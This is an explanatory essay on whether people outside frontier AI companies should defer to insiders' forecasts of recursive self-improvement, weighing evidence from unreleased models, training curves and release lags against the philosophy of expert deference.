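# Access to unreleased AI models as a reason to defer to company insiders

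## What is the case for trusting people who have seen unreleased models?

Frontier companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models; the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An insider works at one of these companies and has access to its non-public models or data. Anyone without that access is an outsider, including independent researchers with good contacts. Insiders work with unreleased models, which exist inside a company but are not available to the public, whether or not the company releases them later. Internal deployment means that a company's own staff use a model, often before a public release and sometimes instead of one.

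During 2026 many insiders came to forecast that AI would soon drive its own improvement. In this loop, usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. The mathematician Irving John Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In 2026 the companies themselves said the loop was near and cited their own operations as evidence.

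According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthropic announced in September that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. "Leading" meant that Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the last few months had convinced him that developers must slow down. In late November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, according to more than two dozen unnamed sources, both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had released.

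Outsiders could inspect little of this. Anthropic did give some access to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, but METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Everyone else is left with the question "Should we believe them?", which Booth (2026) had already asked in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*.

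Part of the difficulty is that companies mean different things when they say recursive self-improvement is "near". Some count any use of AI to improve models, ABC News reported, while others count only a fully autonomous process. By the loose definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago, since developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses the strict definition, which requires an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic had not reached that point.

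Some of the private evidence is technical. For instance, a training curve plots a model's performance against the amount of training it has received. An engineer who sees the error rate still falling steadily at the end of a run has reason to expect that a longer run would produce a better model.

Other evidence comes from the staff's own experience of working with AI, which involves two quantities that are easy to confuse. Personal uplift is how many times faster one worker does their own tasks with AI. Research speedup is how many times faster a company's models improve than they did before AI helped much with the research. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without any AI. This is an estimate of personal uplift, and the research speedup can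 be much smaller because parts of the work do not get faster. If a fraction *p* of a project becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, if half of a project is coding and the other half is waiting for experiments to finish, coding four times faster makes the project 1.6 times faster. Faster coding alone could never make it more than twice as fast. This is Amdahl's law, and Favaro and Clark reported a case of it at Anthropic, where human review of code became a new bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

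### The argument and its premises

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argued on 9 November that readers should have believed insiders sooner. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, and Mowshowitz was surprised that many readers were startled. People with inside information "were already shouting from the rooftops" that it pointed to fast progress, so Mowshowitz argued that readers should have taken that alarm as the normal reaction to the information and adjusted their views in advance. On this account, anyone who changed their mind a great deal in November had made a mistake earlier. At least some of the warnings included a figure. Mowshowitz noted that six weeks before METR's report, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speedup at 1.5 or more.

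Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Insiders see evidence that bears on how fast AI is improving.
2. Outsiders do not see that evidence.
3. That evidence is what drives the insiders' forecasts.
4. Insiders interpret the evidence competently.
5. Insiders report their conclusions faithfully.
6. So outsiders should move their own view toward the insiders' view.

To move in this way, because another person holds a belief and without seeing their reasons, is deference.

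According to premises 1 and 2, company staff have information that outsiders lack. Whether this is true depends on what staff see and how far ahead it puts them. Favaro and Clark argued that only direct evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do), can show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and argued that the recent acceleration is visible only when the data include internal models.

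An insider may also hold a forecast for reasons unrelated to private data, so premise 3 needs to be stated separately. *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) described a competitive San Francisco AI scene that amplifies any worry about AI, and recalled that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were already very anxious a year earlier. Lambert weighed this culture against the possibility that the companies "have seen genuinely scary, specific breakthroughs" and guessed, with much uncertainty, that more of the concern came from the culture, heightened by the daily sight of thousands of AI agents doing useful work. If that is right, much of insiders' concern comes from something outsiders already know about. One way to test this is to show the private data to people from outside that culture and see whether they reach the same conclusions, so premise 3 depends heavily on what outside evaluators found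 when Anthropic let them in.

Premise 4 raises the questions of whether staff can tell how much AI speeds up their own research, how good company insiders' forecasts have been, and whether people with secret information forecast better in other fields. Premise 5 depends on how companies and their staff can exploit claims about unseen models, and on how anyone could check those claims without the models being released. Exploitation was a concern at the time because Anthropic was selling shares to the public, and Amodei acknowledged in September that the company's warnings had brought accusations of hype.

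The argument depends on all five premises. If each has an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%, although a partly false premise may weaken the case without destroying it. The word "toward" in the conclusion also leaves open how far an outsider should defer on the basis of evidence they cannot see.

### The case against

Salvaggio (2026) set out the opposing view in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in the online journal Tech Policy Press eight days after Mowshowitz's post. Salvaggio pointed out that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence and was days away from its stock market listing. But most of the article is about how to interpret the evidence (premise 4). Benchmarks favour problems whose answers a computer can mark right or wrong, and companies now train models on such problems through reinforcement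 learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens the kind of text that led to a correct answer. Scores on checkable tasks such as coding should therefore rise quickly. Salvaggio argued that this does not show that models are advancing in the other ways that self-improvement would require.

Salvaggio supported this by citing an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work. The agents could build the experimental set-up but failed at most of the rest. In particular, they did not change course when an approach had obviously stopped working.

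An insider can always reply that newer models inside the company do better, and an outsider has no way to refute it. But Anthropic has published some evidence on this point. Its staff collected 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that moment, and asked for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. Anthropic reported that its best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time and that Mythos Preview, in April 2026, won 64%. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's own choice had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. So the kind of judgement that Salvaggio doubts seems to be improving, but it still falls well short of that of a researcher who is on the right track. Even this conclusion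 is tentative, because one Claude was marking another.

A simpler objection comes from people's own use of AI. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, discussed a comment from a reader who uses the tools at work every day and wrote, "this is not what I am seeing at all." Believing insiders means discounting such experience. There is some reason to do so, because the forecasts are not based on public models, and Wildeford estimated that companies apply roughly 10,000 times as much computing power to their own AIs as ordinary users have. Still, that is a lot to ask of someone who has only the companies' word for these differences.

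The same disagreement has come up in an online debate that used cars as an analogy. A defender of consulting AI companies argued that someone who wants to know how fast cars will be in five years could reasonably ask the car industry. Critics answered that carmakers gain from exaggeration, since governments may base plans and subsidies on the industry's promises. The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. The defender wanted neither to defer completely to the industry nor to ignore it. One critic would have given the chief executives no weight, but thought that workers and technicians speaking off the record would be useful witnesses, though still biased. The people who spoke to Mills are roughly witnesses of that kind, and some departed from the company line by expressing fear that their executives would choose profits over safety.

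### What an outsider might defer on

Insiders make claims about at least three different things, and access to unreleased models helps with some much more than with others.

Access to unreleased models is most helpful for judging what a model can do today. Someone who has watched a model solve a problem can report that without a theory of AI progress. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years. Before the proof came out, anyone who had watched that model at work knew something about AI's mathematical ability that users of the public models did not. Other people can usually check such claims later, by examining the proof or by testing the model once it is released. Outsiders could not do that testing if companies never released their best models, an option that Mills found under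 debate at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to grow in any case, because preparing a model for release takes effort that a company in a race would rather put into research.

The present speed of research is harder to judge, even from inside. A company can compare its models' recent improvement with their improvement two years ago, but it has to choose a measure and separate what AI contributed from what extra chips and staff contributed. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Favaro and Clark called that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. They also expected the true uplift in March to be somewhat lower than the fourfold figure from the staff poll. METR saw data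 that no other outsider had seen and found that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations". An outsider who defers to insiders on research speed is therefore trusting their interpretation of the evidence as well as their account of what they saw.

Private access helps least with predicting when self-improvement will take off. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, three computer scientists, made this point in December 2024 in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, under the heading "Let's stop deferring to insiders". They granted that insiders know how unreleased models perform, but with so many companies close to the state of the art, they put the advantage at "at most a few months", which is minor in a forecast that looks three years ahead. A few months matter more when models improve faster, so the estimate may be out of date. Their reasoning holds up better, because a forecast of take-off depends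 on things that have not happened yet and that this year's training curves cannot settle. One is whether AI can learn to choose research problems well. Favaro and Clark, who had access to Anthropic's data, called it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could unlock that capacity. The curves also cannot settle Lambert's reasons for doubting that a rapid take-off is coming, which are that the automatable part of research is too narrow, that adding more agents in parallel brings diminishing returns, and that resources and politics hold back the building of large models.

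People who know the technology well disagree about it too. Lambert reports that a podcast host asked three AI researchers how long it would take for AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said about two years. Beren Millidge found that plausible but gave no estimate of his own, and Charlie O'Neill said five to ten years.

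## What do company staff see, and how far ahead does it put them?

The most familiar private evidence is hands-on use. Staff who work with an unreleased model every day learn which tasks it finishes and where it fails, often before anyone has a benchmark for either. Companies also run benchmarks on unreleased models, so staff can compare each model with the next. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, made some of these comparisons public on 4 December 2026. They use the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one score. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article about the figures, Anthropic's strongest released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, while three internal models from August, September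 and November scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. By September, Anthropic's staff had a model that outscored any Claude the public could use in early December.

Training curves are harder to read but give earlier warning. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Its loss on each piece is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and its pretraining loss is the average over text kept out of the training data. The loss falls as predictions improve. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for a model that always gives the right piece a probability of 0.5, and 0.51 for one that always gives it 0.6. Staff can see this loss before the second stage, reinforcement learning, begins, and Kaplan notes that it helps forecast how strong the model will be.

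Outsiders had long argued about whether pretraining had stopped producing much better models. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published its models' losses on the company's internal code in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), while acknowledging that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed this as the first information from a closed company to settle the question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost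 three years later. Someone who believed that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled was therefore roughly right until the end of 2025 and badly wrong within months, and only staff could see the change as it happened. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text.

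Staff who see loss curves can also misjudge models if they rely on pretraining loss alone. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than the later o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scored higher on the AECI (149 against 137) because of its reinforcement learning.

Failed experiments are informative too, and companies have little reason to publish them. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives an example in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026). Some forecasts of very fast progress relied on large gains from scaling up reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders that this scaling would not be enough for massive gains, which gave them a reason to expect slower progress.

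Staff also learn of successful methods early. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before Google's DeepMind published them. These laws concern how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. OpenAI was at first secretive about using reinforcement learning to train models that reason in writing before they answer. A commenter on Shlegeris's post added that staff work on an idea for years before the company knows whether it will succeed. Some of these ideas come to nothing, but the commenter still found them a much better guide than social media posts.

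Staff also see budgets and plans. Outsiders have a fair idea of how much a company spends on computing in total. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) put Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023. Staff can also see how the company divides that computing power among training runs, experiments and customers, though Anthropic has begun to publish a snapshot of the division in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). Staff who plan a training run also know its size and date. When Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, the people preparing that run presumably already knew.

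### Each employee sees part of one company

No single employee has all of this. Companies restrict some projects to the people who work on them, so an engineer may know one training method in detail and nothing about another team's results. Shlegeris estimates that a technical employee still has more than half of the chief executive's information advantage over a well-connected outside researcher.

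Even a company's chief executive is an outsider at every other company. Kaplan could place Anthropic's unreleased models on the AECI but had no score for OpenAI's unreleased November model, as 机器之心 noted. Staff hear rumours about competitors, but these leave large gaps. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was much better than most employees of American companies seem to have expected. Shlegeris heard that OpenAI's staff wrongly assumed other companies already knew about reinforcement learning for written reasoning. So an Anthropic employee forecasting the whole industry has private data about Anthropic, but for the rest relies on much the same material as an informed outsider.

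### The 2.5-month estimate

Shlegeris tried to put a number on the total value of inside information with a thought experiment. Suppose you could have either of two things:

- a crystal ball that shows you everything you would otherwise know *n* months from now;
- a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with the private information that comes with it.

How large must *n* be before you would have no preference between the two? Shlegeris asked company staff this question, and their median answer was close to Shlegeris's own, 2.5 months.

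The number is small because Shlegeris thinks companies hold few secrets that matter for safety. The most valuable ones concern how companies train models to behave well, what goes wrong when they do, and how far colleagues can be trusted under pressure. Early knowledge of what new models can do comes second. Shlegeris thinks competition had by then pushed companies to release models soon after finishing them, and that staff often failed to foresee what mattered anyway. ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who built it. Knowledge of algorithms comes last, because most of what researchers know about the risk of misaligned AI does not depend on the details of training.

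Shlegeris was "not very sure" of the result and wanted someone to run a proper survey. The result is also narrower than what matters for deference. It values the crystal ball by how much it adds to "making AI go well", so a secret about safety training counts for more than a steep training curve. Someone forecasting recursive self-improvement might reverse that order. Shlegeris also talks to company staff all the time, so *n* should be larger for someone who only reads the news and would gain more from the job.

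Months are also a poor measure of a lead when the speed of progress changes, as Shlegeris points out. In the AECI scores that 机器之心 lists, Anthropic's score rose by 10.5 points in the eight months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Its internal models gained as much in the three months from August to November 2026. A lead of 2.5 months was therefore worth about 3 points in the first period and about 9 in the second. The comparison is rough because it mixes released and unreleased models, but the difference is large enough that an unchanged lead in months could still have become a much larger lead in knowledge.

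### How long models have stayed hidden

Release dates are a firmer basis than a thought experiment for estimating how far ahead staff are, although the public learns of hidden models in different ways. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Delaney and Acharya (2025) wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* in late August that the model would not come out for months. In September 2026, the first public sign of an OpenAI model stronger than the newly released GPT-6 Astra was a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the unreleased model had produced the proof.

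| Model | Existed inside the company | What the public got, and when | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Pretraining finished about August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months | Shlegeris |
| o1 (OpenAI) | By November 2023, under the name Q* | Release, September 2024 | About 10 months | Shlegeris |
| o3 (OpenAI) | By December 2024 | Announcement, December 2024; release, April 2025 | About 4 months to release | Epoch AI |
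| Olympiad model (OpenAI) | By summer 2025 | Result, summer 2025; release still months away in August | Several months to release | Delaney and Acharya |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | In internal use about March 2026 | Test results, April 2026 | About 1 month to results | Shlegeris |
| Navier–Stokes model (OpenAI) | By September 2026 | Proof, September 2026 | Unknown | Axios |
| November model (OpenAI) | By November 2026 | Pretraining loss, 22 November 2026 | Unknown; unreleased in early December | 机器之心 |
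| Three internal models (Anthropic) | August, September and November 2026 | Losses and AECI scores, 4 December 2026 | Up to about 4 months to scores; unreleased in early December | 机器之心 |

The gaps do not all measure the same thing. GPT-4's seven months run from the end of pretraining in August 2022 to its public release the following March, so they include the work of turning the pretrained model into a product. Most of the more recent gaps measure how long the public waited for news of a model, which can be much shorter than the wait to use it. Outsiders who see a test result one month after internal deployment learn roughly how strong the model is, but they still can't look for its weaknesses or try it on their own work.

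Still, in the cases with known dates, staff were between one and ten months ahead of the public. If that range is typical, insiders gain direct knowledge of models less than a year before the public does, and often only a few months before.

Competition is the main thing that shortens company staff's lead over outsiders. Shlegeris doubted that OpenAI could still hold back its best model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4, now that rivals were so close behind. Rumour also shortens the lead. Shlegeris often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another, and researchers occasionally let slip what look like important trade secrets.

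Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a capability can remain exclusive. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Once an open model catches up to a closed one, outsiders can study how a model that capable behaves without anyone's permission. But the newest models in Epoch AI's data date from May, before most of the year's acceleration, and the comparison covers only closed models that companies had released. If staff are two or three months ahead of the public models, the open ones are six or seven months behind what staff use.

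The lag in methods may be longer than the lag in scores. Developers of open-weight models probably train them partly on the answers of closed models. This technique, called distillation, can copy an ability without revealing how the original company produced it. One commenter under Shlegeris's post had the impression that companies had kept many trade secrets, and could not reconcile this with how close the open models seemed to be. Possible explanations were that the open models relied on distillation, that they are worse than their scores suggest, or that the secrets do not matter much.

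Other factors also lengthen the lead. Delaney and Acharya expected companies to hold back models that speed up AI research, because such models are worth more to their owners if rivals cannot use them. Shlegeris argued that a company clearly ahead of its rivals no longer needs to release its best model to compete. Even a public release closes only part of the gap, because staff can run the same model with far more computing power than ordinary users can, as Wildeford's estimate implies. Companies also increasingly sell finished applications in which users cannot tell exactly what the model is doing. Shlegeris therefore expected the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term and then grow, perhaps by a lot, once AI was doing much of the research. The models that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in November and December suggest that this growth may have begun, although a few months of data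 cannot establish that it has.

### What a changing gap does to the public trend

The gap between internal and public models also affects how fast progress appears from outside, and the direction of this effect is easy to get wrong. The original model behind *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, extrapolated METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete, which had been doubling at a roughly steady rate. The model gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would come sooner than the last, which is faster than exponential growth. *AI 2027* supported this partly by noting that the delay before release had shrunk, from seven months for GPT-4 to one month for xAI's Grok 3, and mistakenly arguing that accounting for this would favour the faster curve.

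titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, replied in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that it would do the opposite. METR dates each model by its public release, so if the delay between finishing a model and releasing it shrinks, progress looks faster than it is. Suppose a company finished one model in January 2023 and released it in August, then finished another in January 2025 and released it in February. The company finished the models 24 months apart, but a graph of release dates would put them 18 months apart. If task length doubled three times in between, the graph would show a doubling every six months when the true figure was eight.

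The physicist cautioned that GPT-4 had probably improved during the seven months before its release, so its score at release may not describe the earlier model. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed to remove the argument. Conversely, if companies now hold their best models back for longer, the public record will understate how fast their models are improving. METR's work at Anthropic is relevant to whether that is happening.

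### A hidden quantity that outsiders overestimated

Outsiders can try to infer what companies hide, but it is hard to check how well this works because the true values rarely come out. Kaplan made a partial disclosure in December 2026, writing that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and many had taken considerably fewer.

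Vladimir Nesov, who had published such estimates, worked out what had gone wrong in a thread on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Nesov had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 operations to train the Opus 4 models, reasoning from the price of using them, the company's likely profit margin and the efficiency of its chips. A standard rule of thumb shows how sensitive such a guess is. Pretraining takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a short piece of text), counting only the parameters that are active for that token. Nesov's original figures were 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens of training text per parameter:

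6 × (650 × 10^9) × (120 × 650 × 10^9) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

After the disclosure Nesov lowered them to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter:

6 × (450 × 10^9) × (60 × 450 × 10^9) ≈ 0.7 × 10^26

The total depends on the square of the number of parameters, so cutting that number by a third and halving the tokens per parameter reduces the total by a factor of four. Both sets of figures could fit the public prices if Nesov also assumed that Anthropic's chips ran less efficiently, and nothing outsiders could see had ruled out the lower total.

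If a model of known ability took a quarter of the computing power that outsiders supposed, more of its ability came from better methods. Outsiders who relied on the higher estimates would therefore have credited too much of the growth in capabilities to hardware. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated that growth in recent years. This mistake matters for recursive self-improvement because AI researchers, human or artificial, produce the better methods. California and New York both use 10^26 operations as a threshold for regulating frontier models, so lawmakers also had less information than they thought.

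Anthropic's staff had the right numbers all along, so private access clearly beat careful inference here. But outsiders have only the company's word for the answer, and its statement is vague. Nesov pointed out that it covers only "most" of the year's models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

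## How much should evidence you cannot see change your mind?

Vladimir Nesov misjudged how much computing power Anthropic used because Nesov lacked a number that Anthropic's staff had. An outsider who thinks the staff are honest should accept their figure on a question like that. Forecasts are harder because people with the same numbers can still disagree about what will happen. How far an outsider should move toward the insiders' forecast therefore depends on whether they have better information, better judgement or both. It also depends on how likely they would be to make the same forecast if it were false.

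### Better information and better judgement

The philosopher Ned Hall named these two grounds for deference in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004). A database-expert is worth deferring to because they have more information than you do, and an analyst-expert because they are better at judging what a body of evidence supports. A clerk who has just read a patient's test results is a database-expert to the patient's family, while a specialist who hears the same results from the family is an analyst-expert. Hall was writing about how a person's degree of belief should follow objective chance, but the distinction also applies to human advisers.

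Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, draws much the same line without Hall's labels, using a weather forecaster as the example. Someone who defers completely assumes that the forecaster has all of their information and more, and that the forecaster reasons well from it. They should then adopt the forecaster's probability as their own. If P is the listener's probability, P′ is the forecaster's and H is the claim that it will rain, then:

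P(H | the forecaster has P′) = P′(H)

Either assumption can fail. A drunk forecaster may have excellent data and still deserve little trust. A sober one may not know that the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. In the second case the listener should ask what the forecaster would believe after learning about the seeding. With X as the listener's extra information, the rule becomes:

P(H | the forecaster has P′) = P′(H | X)

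Outsiders sometimes have evidence that insiders lack. Suppose an engineer at an AI company gives a 70% chance that AI will do all of the company's research within two years, and an official at an electricity regulator knows that the company's next data centre will be connected to the grid a year late. The official should try to work out what the engineer would think after hearing about the delay, rather than adopt the 70%.

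Elga thinks complete deference is rare. People believe a forecaster who is confident of snow, but if the same forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants, they would think the forecaster was crazy. Everyone has a range of opinions they will accept from an adviser. For some outsiders, an intelligence explosion lies outside that range, so no insider could persuade them of one. The danger is that they would dismiss truly surprising news from inside a company in the same way, so outsiders need a reason for drawing the line where they do.

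### What kind of expert is an insider?

An insider who describes what an unreleased model can do today is mainly a database-expert. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) compares a layperson listening to experts with a juror listening to eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. An outsider can likewise ask whether an insider has used the model, for how long and on what tasks. In another example, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. An Anthropic employee describing OpenAI's unreleased models is often in the speaker's position.

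Judging how fast research is currently moving takes both data and the skill to interpret it. Staff have the raw figures, but estimating a research speedup from them is closer to economics than to machine learning, so an outside economist with less data could still be the better analyst. Outsiders therefore have more reason to accept an insider's figures than the insider's estimate of the speedup.

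Private data helps least with forecasting take-off, which depends mostly on judgement. Some insiders may be excellent analysts of where AI is heading, but so may some professors and professional forecasters, and you cannot identify the excellent analysts by whether they work at an AI company.

According to Elga, an outsider who only partly trusts an adviser should set aside their own reasoning about the disputed question and ask how likely they would have thought the adviser to be right if the two of them disagreed. That probability is the weight the adviser's judgement deserves. This method is easy to apply when two friends of equal skill get different answers to a multiplication problem. Elga contrasts this with the case of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those related questions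 too, so she does not regard Beth as an equally good judge of abortion. If Ann set all of those questions aside as well, too little of her moral outlook would remain for her to have a definite opinion of Beth's judgement.

Disputes about recursive self-improvement similarly involve several connected disagreements. A sceptic such as Salvaggio disagrees with many insiders about take-off, what benchmarks measure, and whether training on checkable problems produces wider abilities. Such a sceptic can consistently regard insiders as poor judges of take-off, and a believer can consistently disagree, so Elga's rule will not settle the argument. But the rule does not justify ignoring insiders' information. A sceptic can believe an insider's report that a loss curve fell while doubting that the fall will lead to an intelligence explosion.

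Many experts are also unsure how far to trust their own opinions, and standard formulas for deference fail in those cases. *Deference done better* proposes a more practical definition, in which deferring to someone means you would rather use their opinions than your own, whatever the decision. By that standard, an outsider might rely on an engineer's opinion when deciding whether to give a new model a difficult programming job, but not when deciding whether to stop saving for retirement.

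### Goldman's tests for a lay person

Goldman asks how a lay person can choose between rival experts without becoming one, and lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the experts by others, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Experts' arguments give a lay person only limited help in deciding whom to believe, because much of an expert's case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the lay person cannot check. A lay person can still notice when one side answers every point and the other does not, which is some sign that the first side knows more. But Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply may only reflect practice at debating. Secrecy weakens this test further for AI companies, because an insider who is not allowed to describe an unreleased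 model cannot properly defend a claim about it, and a critic who has never seen the model cannot rebut the claim.

Company researchers often have impressive credentials, but these mostly show that other experts respect the researchers' skill at building models. Credentials are weaker evidence of skill at forecasting what a whole industry will do.

Outsiders can often find out about interests more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 paper in which Friedberg and colleagues compared published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such a gap can arise without anyone lying. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because the other experts a lay person might consult would share it too. A research community that competes for money may habitually exaggerate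 the strength of its evidence, especially to outsiders. This worry applies directly to AI companies, which compete for investment on a very large scale.

Goldman thinks track records may be a lay person's best evidence. Some claims that only specialists can assess now can be checked by anyone later. In 2001 only specialists could assess the claim that there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check it. Similarly, outsiders can check claims about an unreleased model once the company releases it. But they can check a forecast of take-off only when take-off happens or fails to happen, which is too late for the forecast to be useful. In the meantime they can score insiders' shorter-term forecasts, but then they have to assume that skill at those carries over to forecasting take-off.

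### Turning testimony into odds

Probability theory has a standard rule for how much a piece of testimony should change a belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before hearing the testimony, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the testimony if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

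Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider gives a 20% chance that AI will soon drive its own improvement, and an insider then forecasts that it will. The outsider thinks the insider would make this forecast with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.5 if it were false. The prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so the posterior odds are 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4, which is a probability of 0.4/1.4, or about 29%.

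Now suppose the insider would say it only 10% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio rises to 8, the posterior odds to 2 and the probability to about 67%. The insider's words and the outsider's starting point are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often the insider would make the claim if it were false.

| Prior belief (illustrative) | After testimony with a 50% false-alarm rate | After testimony with a 10% false-alarm rate |
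|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 30% |
| 20% | 29% | 67% |
| 50% | 62% | 89% |

An outsider should therefore focus less on how confident insiders sound and more on what they would say if progress were about to slow down. If a company's culture amplifies every worry, as Lambert suspects, or if staff gain from sounding excited, the false-alarm rate is high. It is also high for cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker risks nothing by making and the listener cannot verify. It should be lower for someone who loses money or risks their job by speaking.

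In *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, Roussos (2020) raises several objections to treating expert testimony this way. Suppose a weather app gives a 30% chance that a hurricane will strike London on Thursday. The calculation mixes the app's forecast with your own prior, though you may know nothing about hurricanes and may never have considered whether one could strike London. It also uses the 30% only through how likely you thought the app was to display that figure. Roussos finds it more natural to adopt the 30% outright when the source is an expert.

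The case for adopting a forecaster's probability is clearest when the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that the things they call 30% likely happen 30% of the time. Weather services make enough forecasts for anyone to check this. Roussos notes that calibration does not help with events that happen only once, and a take-off in AI would be one. Adopting an insider's 70% would mean assuming that the insider is calibrated, which nobody can measure. With the odds rule, an outsider at least has to state their assumptions, even if the inputs are rough guesses.

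### Ten colleagues who saw the same curves

Journalists often add weight to a story by counting sources, and Goldman shows when the count matters. Let X be the event that one expert believes the claim H, and let Y be the event that a second expert believes it. The likelihood ratio for hearing from both is:

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

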